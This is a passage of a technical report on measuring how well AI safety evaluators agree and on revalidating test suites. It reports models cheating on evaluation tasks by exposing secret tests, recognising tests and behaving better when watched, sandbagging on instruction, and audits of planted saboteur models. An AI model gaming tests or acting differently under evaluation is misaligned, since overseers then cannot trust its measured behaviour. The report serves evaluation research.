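| UK game, phase one | 1 of 2 | At least 3% | 3 of 3 | At least 37% |
| UK game, phase two | 1 of 2 | At least 3% | 2 of 3 | At least 14% |

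A mediocre auditor could get a perfect score on five models. One that catches 70% of saboteurs and wrongly flags 30% of benign models would have about a one in six chance of judging all five correctly (0.7³ × 0.7² = 0.17). Anthropic's result shows, for the first time, that its audit can catch a saboteur of this kind, but it doesn't show how often the audit would do so.

A small panel can provide stronger evidence when the auditors do badly. In phase one, the UK auditors flagged all three benign models, which would happen only about once in 8,000 games if their false alarm rate were 5%. This is strong evidence against any claim that their method rarely raises false alarms on models like these, but it is not evidence about models without planted oddities or added layers. The one miss in each phase is much weaker evidence of low sensitivity, because an auditor with 90% sensitivity would still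 miss at least one of two flawed models 19% of the time.

Combining the results of these exercises would not give a better estimate, because the auditors, their access and the planted flaws all differed. The average would not describe any actual evaluator. Two of the exercises also used the same Haiku model.

Automated auditors make audits easy to repeat, but repeating one on the same model does not add a new case. AuditBench's success rates also do not penalise wrong accusations, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent could make ten guesses per run.

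Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates from their games because they had ten models and one team of auditors, and they couldn't repeat a game with people who had seen the answers. They think auditing games are currently good for finding out how methods fail.

### How the games differ from a blind proficiency test

All the auditors knew they were in a game, so these were declared tests even though the builders hid the answers. The auditors may have searched harder than usual, as the drug-testing laboratories seem to have done. Auditors in a game also expect to find flaws, and these games had many. The only model in the Haiku game was flawed, as were two or three models out of five in the others. An auditor who expects so many flaws will be quicker to accuse a benign model, as the verdict on Yew suggests. Results from games may therefore overstate both how many flaws an evaluator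 would catch in ordinary work and how many false alarms it would raise.

The organisers were not independent either. Anthropic built the saboteurs, ran the audit on them and supplied the auditor, who was also an author of the study. In the Haiku game, the team that built the model also graded the answers. The UK game had a referee and a rule that auditors must report any leaked information, but the builders, the auditors and the referee all worked on the same project. An outside certifier would want to keep these roles apart, though the overlap doesn't mean that anyone cheated.

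The saboteur audit was the most like ordinary auditing, because Petri ran with its normal settings and the auditor does the same job for real releases. Anthropic could make it a blind test by disguising a saboteur as one of the checkpoints for a real release.

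## Scoring evaluators and comparing their results

Suppose six evaluators run the same suite on the same model and report rates of compliance with harmful requests that range from 28% to 45%. To judge which of them measured well, an organiser needs a value to compare the results with and a limit on how far a result may be from it. Chemists get the rules for both from ISO 13528, *Statistical methods for use in proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison* (2022), which supplements the standard for organisations that run proficiency tests. ISO 13528 allows the test item to be a data set and the result to be an expert's judgement, though it doesn't mention AI.

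A compliance rate depends on the requests and on what counts as compliance, so the organiser has to set both. If evaluators write their own requests, the organiser can score only whether each evaluator reached the right verdict on the model.

### Setting the assigned value

The organiser can take the assigned value from a reference measurement or from the participants' own results. Australia's National Measurement Institute uses reference methods for some substances that are hard to measure. It also sets values beforehand for made-to-order tests, which a laboratory can take at any time of year. Setting values beforehand would suit AI safety testing, which has few evaluators. The organiser could use a reference model whose compliance rate a second laboratory has already measured, with people checking the grades.

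If no reference measurement exists, the organiser can use a robust consensus, which is an average that a few extreme results barely affect. The median is the simplest. If five evaluators report 30%, 31%, 33%, 34% and 60%, the mean is 37.6% but the median is 33%.

A median does not protect against an error that most participants share. Suppose four of five evaluators use the same language model as their grader, and it misses harmful advice given inside stories. They report 12%, 13%, 14% and 15%. The fifth has people read every reply and correctly reports 32%. The median is 14%, so the only correct result looks 18 points too high. Adding more evaluators with the same grader would make the wrong answer look more certain.

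ISO 13528 advises that setting assigned values independently of the participants generally has advantages. It also describes using the consensus of selected expert laboratories as the assigned value, and comparing a consensus with an independent reference value. For AI, people could label a random sample of the replies to check whether the consensus is roughly right.

### z-scores and En scores

The z-score compares an evaluator's error with the spread expected among competent evaluators:

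z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the evaluator's result, X is the assigned value and σ is the expected spread. By convention, an absolute z-score above 2 calls for an investigation, and one of 3 or more calls for corrective action. If competent evaluators' results follow a normal distribution, about 1 in 20 will have a z-score outside ±2 by chance, and about 1 in 370 will have one outside ±3.

If an evaluator reports 45% harmful compliance when the assigned value is 32% and σ is 4 points, then z = (45 − 32) / 4 = 3.25, and the evaluator has to find and correct the cause of the discrepancy.

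The result depends heavily on σ. If the organiser calculated σ from the spread of the participants' results and they disagreed widely, σ might be 8 points. The same evaluator would then have a z-score of 1.6 and pass because the others also did badly. The organiser can avoid this by setting σ in advance to a third of the largest error users can tolerate. A limit of 12 points gives the σ of 4 used here.

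The En score compares the error with the uncertainties that the evaluator and the organiser have stated:

En = (x − X) / √(U² + U_ref²)

U is the evaluator's expanded uncertainty, usually two standard errors, and U_ref is the expanded uncertainty of the assigned value. An En score above 1 or below −1 means that the stated uncertainties don't explain the difference. For a difference of 13 points and uncertainties of 6 and 5 points, En = 13 / √(36 + 25) = 1.7, which also requires action.

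The two scores can disagree, as these examples with σ = 4 show:

| Evaluator's result | Assigned value | z | En | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 ± 6 | 32 ± 5 | 3.25 | 1.7 | Too far off, and the stated uncertainty is too small |
| 45 ± 15 | 32 ± 5 | 3.25 | 0.8 | Realistic about its uncertainty, but too imprecise to use |
| 36 ± 2 | 32 ± 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | Close enough to use, but overconfident |
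| 45 ± 6 | 32 ± 17 | 3.25 | 0.7 | The assigned value is too uncertain to judge the evaluator |

The ±17 in the last row is the uncertainty of the reference model measured with 50 scenarios in the earlier example. That row's z-score of 3.25 is misleading because the ordinary z-score is calculated as if the assigned value were exact. The z′ (z-prime) variant combines the standard uncertainty of the assigned value with σ. In the first row, that uncertainty is 2.5 points, so z′ = 13 / √(4² + 2.5²) = 2.8, which requires investigation but not yet correction. Because the choice of score can change the required action, the organiser should make it before seeing any results.

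### Scoring yes-or-no findings

These formulas don't work for a verdict such as "this model falsely claims to have run code". If the organiser has an answer key, it can count each evaluator's misses and false alarms and calculate confidence limits as it would for a suite. If findings are graded by severity, calling a severe flaw harmless should count as a larger error than calling it minor.

When two evaluators have examined the same models, the comparison depends only on the models they disagree about. Suppose evaluator A catches 36 of 40 flawed models and B catches 30. Both catch 28, A alone catches 8, and B alone catches 2. If they were equally good, each of the ten disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time. A's lead of six models is therefore only weak evidence that A is better.

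Without an answer key, the organiser can measure only agreement, and a high percentage may mean very little. Suppose A and B each flag 5 of 100 models, but never the same one. They agree on 90 models, yet evaluators who each flagged 5% at random would agree on 90.5% on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095 = −0.05, so they agree no more often than chance would predict. Even a kappa of 1 would not show that they were right, since both could be making the same mistakes.

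### Repeatability and reproducibility

Repeatability is how closely an evaluator's results agree when it repeats a measurement with the same set-up. Reproducibility is how closely the results of different evaluators agree when each uses its own staff and equipment. Suppose three evaluators each run a suite three times:

| Evaluator | Harmful compliance in three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31%, 32%, 33% | 32% |
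| B | 44%, 45%, 46% | 45% |
| C | 34%, 35%, 36% | 35% |

Each evaluator's repeated results have a standard deviation of 1 point, but results from different evaluators have a standard deviation of about 7 points. B could repeat its test a hundred times and report 45% with a tiny margin of error, but that margin would not include whatever makes B's results differ from those of A and C.

The pilot exercise of the international network of AI safety institutes had this problem. In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model with public weights, on public benchmarks. For SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, they deliberately used different prompts, as Singapore AISI reports:

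| Institute | Instructions | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic | 0 | No | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Basic | 4 | No | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed, tuned to the benchmark | 0 | Yes | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The UK and US scores differ by 9.4 points, although each institute stated an uncertainty of less than half a point. Even if those figures are single standard errors, which have to be doubled for the En formula, the En score is 9.4 / √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 9.4. The stated uncertainties did not include the effect of prompt choice. The US and UK prompts also differed in two ways, so the scores alone cannot show whether the instructions or the reasoning mattered more.

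The institutes had not planned the differences on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples, and the US and Singapore used the same eight, but the scores differed by more than 5 points. When the teams shared their code and logs, they found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted the final answer from its replies in different ways. Correcting this raised Singapore's score from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the 96.4% from the US and 94.8% from the UK. If the institutes had published separately, readers might have attributed the original gap to the model.

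### The 2025 exercises

After a second exercise in early 2025, the network tested AI agents in July. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. In Singapore's part, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One task was to post a file of tweets, one of which contained a password.

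Singapore ran the main tests itself, and the other institutes judged the transcripts in their own languages. The exercise therefore compared human and automated graders more than it tested whether each institute could reproduce the whole evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* finds the same division of work in all three exercises, with the lead institutes running the models. Kenya's institute contributed ten fraud tasks to the July exercise, but the paper found no record of it running a model. A proficiency certificate should name the parts of the evaluation that the participant carried out.

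Two language models also graded the transcripts. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human verdicts on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. If evaluators had used either model as their grader, their consensus would probably have had the same bias.

The human verdicts weren't a perfect standard either. Annotators sometimes disagreed on whether the same transcript showed harm, for example when an agent sent personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some gave a verdict on difficult cases anyway, while others marked them "not applicable". The exercise calculated the pass rate by dividing passes by all tasks, so marking 16 transcripts "not applicable" instead of passing them would lower the rate by 10 percentage points.

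People and the grading models disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The grading models may be weaker in those languages, the translations may be poor, or the annotators may be stricter. Each language mostly had its own annotators, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations. It would help if at least two institutes judged a shared set of transcripts in each language. The exercise did something similar for English, where Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's verdicts.

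### One model, two harnesses

On one day in September 2026, ARC Prize, a non-profit that makes AI benchmarks, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The two headline scores differ in one more setting, because Astra used its "max" reasoning effort for 62.7% and "high" for 99.9%. At equal effort, the gaps are:

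| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

With σ = 4, a difference of 37 points would give a z-score above 9, but neither score is a mistake. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A z-score would be meaningless here because the two scores measure different things.

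A report that omits the harness can therefore mislead readers badly. Many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model that had used the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison.

OpenAI staff had already read the logs to investigate GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. They saw that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out each game again at every step. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results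 for Astra support its claim that these features matter a great deal. OpenAI gives only the combined gain, so readers can't tell how much each setting contributed.

In a safety suite, an agent that forgets what it learned about a network after every command may fail a hacking test that it would pass with a better memory.

### Tracing a disagreement

To find out why an evaluator's result differs from the assigned value, the organiser can replace one part of the evaluator's set-up at a time. Here is how that might look for the evaluator who reported 45%, with invented numbers:

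| Part replaced with the organiser's version | Compliance rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Grader, on the same transcripts | 36% |
| System prompt | 35% |
| Harness | 33% |
| Sampling settings and serving software | 32% |

Regrading comes first because it needs no new runs of the model. It also compares two graders on the same replies, so the drop of 9 points cannot come from chance differences between runs. The remaining steps need new runs. With 500 requests, two independent runs of the same set-up would typically differ by about 3 points, so the smaller drops in the table may be due to chance. The organiser would have to repeat those runs before attributing the drops to the harness or the prompt.

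Sampling includes the number of attempts, which can change the score. If a model complies with each harmful request 10% of the time, an evaluator who tries each request once will report about 10%, while one who tries five times and counts any compliance will report about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Temperature, the setting for how randomly a model chooses its words, may matter less. In the July exercise, Korea's institute tested one agent at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with five runs at each, and found no significant difference.

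The contribution of one part can depend on the others. Going from no reasoning to maximum reasoning raised Astra's score by 27.5 points in the Standard harness but by only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter. Replacing the parts in a different order may therefore change how much of the difference in results an organiser attributes to each. If two parts both seem to matter, all four combinations are worth testing.

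### Identical requests, different answers

Even if evaluators use the same prompts and settings, the software that serves a model can make their results differ. Zhu and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. They wanted to use language models as observers that judge solutions to arithmetic problems. They set in advance how consistent the observers had to be on two tests, and the observers failed both.

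In one test, an observer estimated how likely each of four solutions was to be correct. When it repeated the task, its estimates typically changed by less than one percentage point. But its rankings of the four solutions correlated at only 0.40 between repeats, well below the required 0.90. In 84% of the tasks, the solutions were all correct or all wrong, so their estimates were almost identical and tiny changes reversed their order. No observer could have met the requirement on these tasks, and Zhu and Zhang concluded that they should have run a pilot before setting it.

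In the other test, they sent 100 requests to rank ten candidates, then sent exactly the same requests again at least a day later. Only 78 of the 100 rankings were identical both times, fewer than the 99 they had required. The top choice was the same in 95 of them. Follow-up tests found about as much disagreement within a day as between days, and other providers' models had similar problems.

One likely reason is that providers process many users' requests together, and the batch size slightly changes the rounding in the model's calculations. As with a model stored at lower precision, this can reverse a close decision, even at a temperature of zero. When Zhu and Zhang ran a model on their own server with software designed to prevent this, 1.3% of well-formed rankings differed between repeats. The figure rose to 10.8% when the server was also handling eight other streams of requests. They don't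 claim this proves the cause on commercial services, whose load they couldn't see.

These results don't show how often a grader would change a plain pass-or-fail verdict. An exact ranking of ten candidates changes much more easily, because swapping any two neighbours counts as a failure. But if a suite fails a model after three bad replies, the result can depend on one borderline verdict. Evaluators should therefore grade a sample of replies several times before a comparison, and the organiser should allow for the scatter when setting σ. Evaluators can also combine several gradings by a rule fixed in advance. In Zhu and Zhang's simulation, two rankings that each combined five attempts matched exactly 98% of the time.

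### Agreeing on a common procedure

In July 2026, the network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends that evaluators always use the same graders and scoring rules when they compare results. Whether they should also use the same prompts depends on the purpose of the comparison, because a prompt that suits one model may make another seem less capable than it is.

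Evaluators who tune their prompts should use different items for tuning than for the results they report, or they may overestimate the model's ability. They should also keep complete logs from the model and the grader, including the software version, provider and settings. Without such logs, the three institutes in the pilot would have had trouble explaining their GSM8K scores.

Another recommendation is to compare early results with the developer's published scores, in case a provider is running a degraded version of the model. This is a sensible way to find faults, but treating the developer's score as the assigned value would be risky because the developer could be wrong and has an interest in the result.

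OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives similar advice on harnesses. To compare models, evaluators should use one shared harness, or a fixed set of standard harnesses chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget. To find the most a model can do, they should use the strongest realistic set-up. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack a realistic adversary could make.

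A model's score also depends on how many tokens (the units of text it processes) it is allowed to use. OpenAI cites a UK test of hacking skills in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at the higher limit, so they were a lower bound on what the model could do.

OpenAI suggests its open-source coding tool, Codex CLI, as a possible shared harness, and asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline test with it. Outsiders can easily inspect Codex, but it might suit OpenAI's models better than others. An organiser comparing several developers' models could include a second harness not made by OpenAI and check whether the models' ranking changes.

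If every participant in a proficiency test has to use the organiser's harness, the test measures whether they can follow a procedure, but not whether they can build a good harness. The organiser could add a second round in which participants test the same model with their usual methods. An evaluator who does well only in the first round can run a test correctly but has trouble designing one.

Neither document settles how to compare tests of whether a model tends to misbehave. NAAIMES excludes tests of such tendencies, safeguards and agents, and OpenAI doesn't try to resolve how outside evaluators should test for misalignment. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

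## Revalidating the suite when a new model version arrives

A suite can start giving wrong results when a new model version arrives, even if nobody has changed the suite and all evaluators follow the same procedure. A certifier may have shown that the suite catches 90% of flawed models built last year, but this year's model may cheat on the tasks, refuse to attempt them or recognise that it is being tested.

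### Tasks that run out

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI agents by their time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR runs each agent on 228 tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

On 8 May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are that long, which leaves very little data to estimate the upper end of the curve.

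METR had enlarged the suite only that January, from 170 tasks to 228, increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It had timed people on only 5 of those 31, and the other lengths are estimates. By February, a progress report from METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

An upper confidence limit far above the estimate is one warning sign. For Claude Opus 4.5, the limit was 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite and still 2.3 times the estimate on the enlarged one.

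A suite can still inform some decisions about models that exceed its ceiling. If a developer has to add safeguards once a model's time horizon passes 8 hours, a result of "at least 16 hours" is enough to show that they are required. But the suite can't rank two models above the ceiling or show whether either has passed a 20-hour threshold.

### Cheating

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on its ReAct harness. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how evaluators score these attempts:

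| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still judged, based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. An evaluator whose suite no longer gives robust results may therefore have to rely on the developer's evidence.

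A large gap between the three figures is the warning sign. Counting cheating as failure can understate a dangerous capability, because a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly. Evaluators can fix the loopholes and rerun those tasks. They can also reword the instructions, but METR believes wording affects how often models cheat, so a lower cheating rate afterwards may not mean the model is more honest.

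### Refusals

A model that refuses a question may or may not know the answer. In April 2026, SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models on biology relevant to biosecurity, examined two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and compared them with earlier models. Claude Opus 4 had refused over 90% of questions about especially dangerous pathogens and more than half of a set on molecular biology. GPT-5.4 had refused 35% of the pathogen questions. The GPT-5.5 version tested on both sets refused almost no questions.

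SecureBio therefore also gives "refusal-corrected" scores, which leave out refused questions. These scores are accurate only if the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. Suppose a model refuses 35 of 100 questions and gets 42 of the other 65 right. Its corrected score is 65%, but it could know anywhere from 42% to 77% of the answers. If it refuses 90 questions and gets 6 of the other 10 right, the range is 6% to 96%, so the corrected score of 60% is very weak evidence of how much the model knows.

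Some refusals also contained help. In one agent task, the GPT-5.5 version stated a refusal in every run, but in many runs it then searched the web and proposed an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original, riskier task. A grader that looks for an opening refusal would have marked these replies as safe.

If the refusal rate changes suddenly, evaluators should read a sample of refusals and check whether any contain answers. To measure ability, they can ask the developer for a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI gave METR both the final Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably for this purpose.

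### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness can rise during training. It reportedly rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run at OpenAI. METR also observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment.

How much test recognition weakens a suite depends on which requests the model recognises. Suppose a model falsely claims to have run code in 2% of its replies, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a random 20.6% of requests, the visible rate falls to about 1.6%. With a perfect grader, a suite of 500 requests that fails a model after three bad replies would still catch it 98.6% of the time. But if the model recognises every request that would otherwise have led to a false claim, the suite will detect no false claims.

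Evaluators can search transcripts for the model's remarks about being in a test. They can also compare its behaviour on the suite's items with its behaviour on requests taken from real use. If it misbehaves noticeably less often on the suite's items, it may be recognising them as tests.

### Leaked items

If a model does much better on public items than on private ones, it may have seen the public ones in training. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. In March 2026, METR recalculated its results with only the private tasks, and most models' 50% time horizons changed by no more than 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

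This probably isn't a leak, although it looks like one. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the relevant ones. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five public AI research tasks about optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

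The comparison can't show whether there was a leak, because the public and private tasks differ in kind. The makers of a suite could avoid this problem by pairing every item they publish with a private one on the same subject and of the same difficulty. A gap in scores between the paired items would be much better evidence of a leak.

### Outdated reference models

Reference models also become outdated. The main AuditBench set, for instance, tests only how well a suite catches flaws in Llama 3.3 70B. A newer model is probably better at concealing a behaviour and at noticing that it is being tested.

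If evaluators start to catch every reference model with little effort, either their methods have improved or the models have become too easy to catch. To find out which, builders can train the same behaviours into a current base model. They have to measure the behaviours again before running the suite, because the new base may not have learned them as strongly. If the suite then catches 29 of 29 old reference models but only 20 of 29 new ones, its sensitivity for current models is closer to 69% than to 100%.

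### Deciding what to redo

There is no agreed rule for which changes require revalidation, but evaluators have reviewed minor versions more lightly. METR had concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or models copying themselves out of control. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged it a low-risk incremental improvement. METR found no risk-critical changes in what the model could access, its architecture or its training incentives, and measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend.

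METR was carrying over a finding about models, not about its suite, but a certifier could ask similar questions about the suite. One possible rule has three levels:

| What has changed | What to redo |
|---|---|
| Serving software, numerical precision, or a small update to the same base model | Spot check |
| The grader, harness, tools or token limit; a substantial new stage of training; or a warning sign in a spot check | Partial rerun |
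| The base model or architecture; a large share of the items; the kind of use, such as agents instead of chat; or a failed partial rerun | New certificate |

For hosted models, the developer may be the only one who knows whether the base model has changed. If the developer won't tell the certifier, the safe course is to assume that the base model has changed.

A spot check tests whether the equipment still works. Testers repeat the known-answer run with scripted replies and run a few frozen reference models to see whether the models still give their assigned values. They also label a sample of the new version's replies to recalibrate the grader and read transcripts for the warning signs above.

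In a partial rerun, testers also try the suite on a small set of new reference models. Suppose they build ten flawed models and decide beforehand to seek a new certificate if the suite catches seven or fewer. A suite with 90% sensitivity would fail this check about 7% of the time. The failure rate would rise to 95% if sensitivity had fallen to 50%, but only to 32% if it had fallen to 80%. A check with ten models can therefore reveal a serious fault, but it would usually miss a modest decline in sensitivity.

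A new certificate for the example claim about false reports of running code needs all 29 flawed and 59 clean models, built on a current base. If the developer won't allow outsiders to train flawed versions of its own model, builders can use a recent open-weight model as the base instead. This gives weaker evidence because the open-weight model and the developer's model may respond differently to the suite.

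### Fresh elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, for example by choosing a suitable harness and fixing problems that make it fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Settings that suited the last version may hold back the new one. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, so reusing the old harness could hide a large gain. METR chooses the settings for each model using a small set of development tasks, separate from its test set.

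New settings also make it harder to compare versions. Suppose the previous version scored 50 with the old harness, and the new version scores 52 with that harness and 60 with a better one. Only 2 of the 10 extra points appear when both versions use the old harness. Evaluators should report both of the new version's scores and use the higher one to judge danger. The previous version might also score higher with the new harness, so it is worth rerunning.

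### Linking the old suite to the new one

After the makers replace worn-out tasks, a score on the new suite no longer means what it did on the old one. If the old suite had a safety threshold of 60, the certifier needs to know what score on the new suite corresponds to it. One way to find out is to run both suites on anchors, here three frozen models:

| Frozen model | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
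| A | 40 | 30 |
| B | 55 | 44 |
| C | 70 | 58 |

From A to C, the old score rises by 30 points and the new score by 28, so the slope is 28 / 30 = 0.933. The line has to pass through A, so the constant is 30 − 0.933 × 40 = −7.3:

new = 0.933 × old − 7.3

The old threshold of 60 becomes 0.933 × 60 − 7.3 = 48.7.

The three models happen to lie exactly on the line, which makes the link look more certain than it is. If each new score has a standard error of 3 points, the new threshold has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the correct value could easily be anywhere from 45 to 52. A certifier might choose whichever end of that range is safer for the property being measured.

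The link can't be relied on above an old score of 70, because none of the frozen models scored higher. Even if the line stayed straight, the standard error at an old score of 90 would be about 5.2 points. But the line can't stay straight over the whole range, since it converts an old score of 0 to an impossible −7.3 and a perfect old score to only 86.

High scores can't be converted reliably, mainly because the old suite has a ceiling. If two strong models both score 97 on the old suite, the line predicts 83 for each on the new one, but the real scores might be 70 and 92 because the new suite has harder tasks on which the models differ. The old suite didn't measure that difference, so no formula can recover it from the old scores. A threshold of 60 is safe to convert because it lies between the scores of models B and C. To convert a threshold of 80, the certifier would need a frozen model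 that scores above 80 but is still well below the old suite's ceiling.

A link also assumes that both suites measure the same thing. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Models were weaker at such judgement than at coding. If a certifier linked a coding suite to one that mixes coding and judgement tasks, the line would depend on how good the chosen frozen models were at judgement. Scoring the two kinds of task separately would avoid this.

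Even a good link only converts the threshold, so testers still have to run reference models to show that the new suite catches what it should at 48.7.

### Item response theory

Frozen models link total scores. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, works with single items. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. They modelled the chance that a model passes an item as

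P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. On a safety benchmark, "ability" can mean a tendency to refuse harmful requests. If an item has b = 0 and a = 2, a model with θ = 0 has a 50% chance of passing it, and a model with θ = 1 has an 88% chance.

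Revalidation benefits because two models can take different items and still get results on the same scale. If the suite's makers keep some old items as anchors and hold their difficulties fixed, they can place the new items on the old scale. The threshold is then a value of θ and doesn't need converting. The makers also have to check the anchors. If new models pass an anchor far more often than their other answers predict, it may have leaked, and the makers should drop it.

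Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the eight benchmarks measure three at least partly separate factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. These factors explained 77% of the variation in ability between models. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A single combined score could therefore rise just because a new version refuses more of everything, so a certifier should link each ability separately.

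They also used the method to estimate a model's full score on several benchmarks from about ten items, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers. This cut the cost by 97–99%. Ten randomly chosen items gave less accurate estimates, but with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Short tests like these would suit spot checks of minor updates.

However, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that these results do not show that the items will stay informative for future models. They chose items using a random 75% of the models and tested them on the rest, so the test models came from the same generations as the others. A stricter check would choose items using older models and test them on newer ones.

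An item gives little information about a model that is much too strong for it. The information is a² × P × (1 − P), which for the item above is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 when θ = 0. For a much stronger model with θ = 3, P is 99.75% and the information is only about 0.01. The standard error is one divided by the square root of the total information, so a test of 25 such items has a standard error of 0.2 for the first model and about 2 for the second. The shortened test is almost useless for the stronger model, although every item still works as it did before.

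Estimating a and b also takes many models. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the formula separately to two halves of their models, the 25 most discriminating items on one benchmark kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. Adding reasonable prior assumptions raised this to 68%. A certifier with only ten models would have far less data for these estimates.

Item-level records can also reveal an unannounced new version. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried 16 hosted models again with 500 items each and compared the answers with earlier ones. This correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. They also detected most models that had been instructed through a system prompt to behave more cautiously during evaluations, with a false alarm rate of 10%. Some of those models changed their behaviour on every item, and detecting them usually required comparison with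 an earlier ability estimate. That comparison doesn't work for a new version, because its ability may have changed for ordinary reasons. Models trained to underperform might also be harder to detect than models that are only instructed to.

### Restating past results

Sometimes the fault is in the analysis, and the evaluator has to correct published results, as METR did on 3 March 2026. Its curve-fitting method had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, which succeed on most of the tasks, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

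The error differed between models, so METR couldn't correct the old figures by multiplying them all by the same number. It needed each model's result on every task. Certifiers should therefore keep item-level results as well as final scores. After a correction, they should check whether any past decision would change. For example, a 20% cut would move a model from 11 hours to 8.8, which would put it below a 10-hour threshold.

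METR's note on the correction gives another example of how fragile results near a ceiling can be. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR counted all the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The added successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 35%, but METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more.

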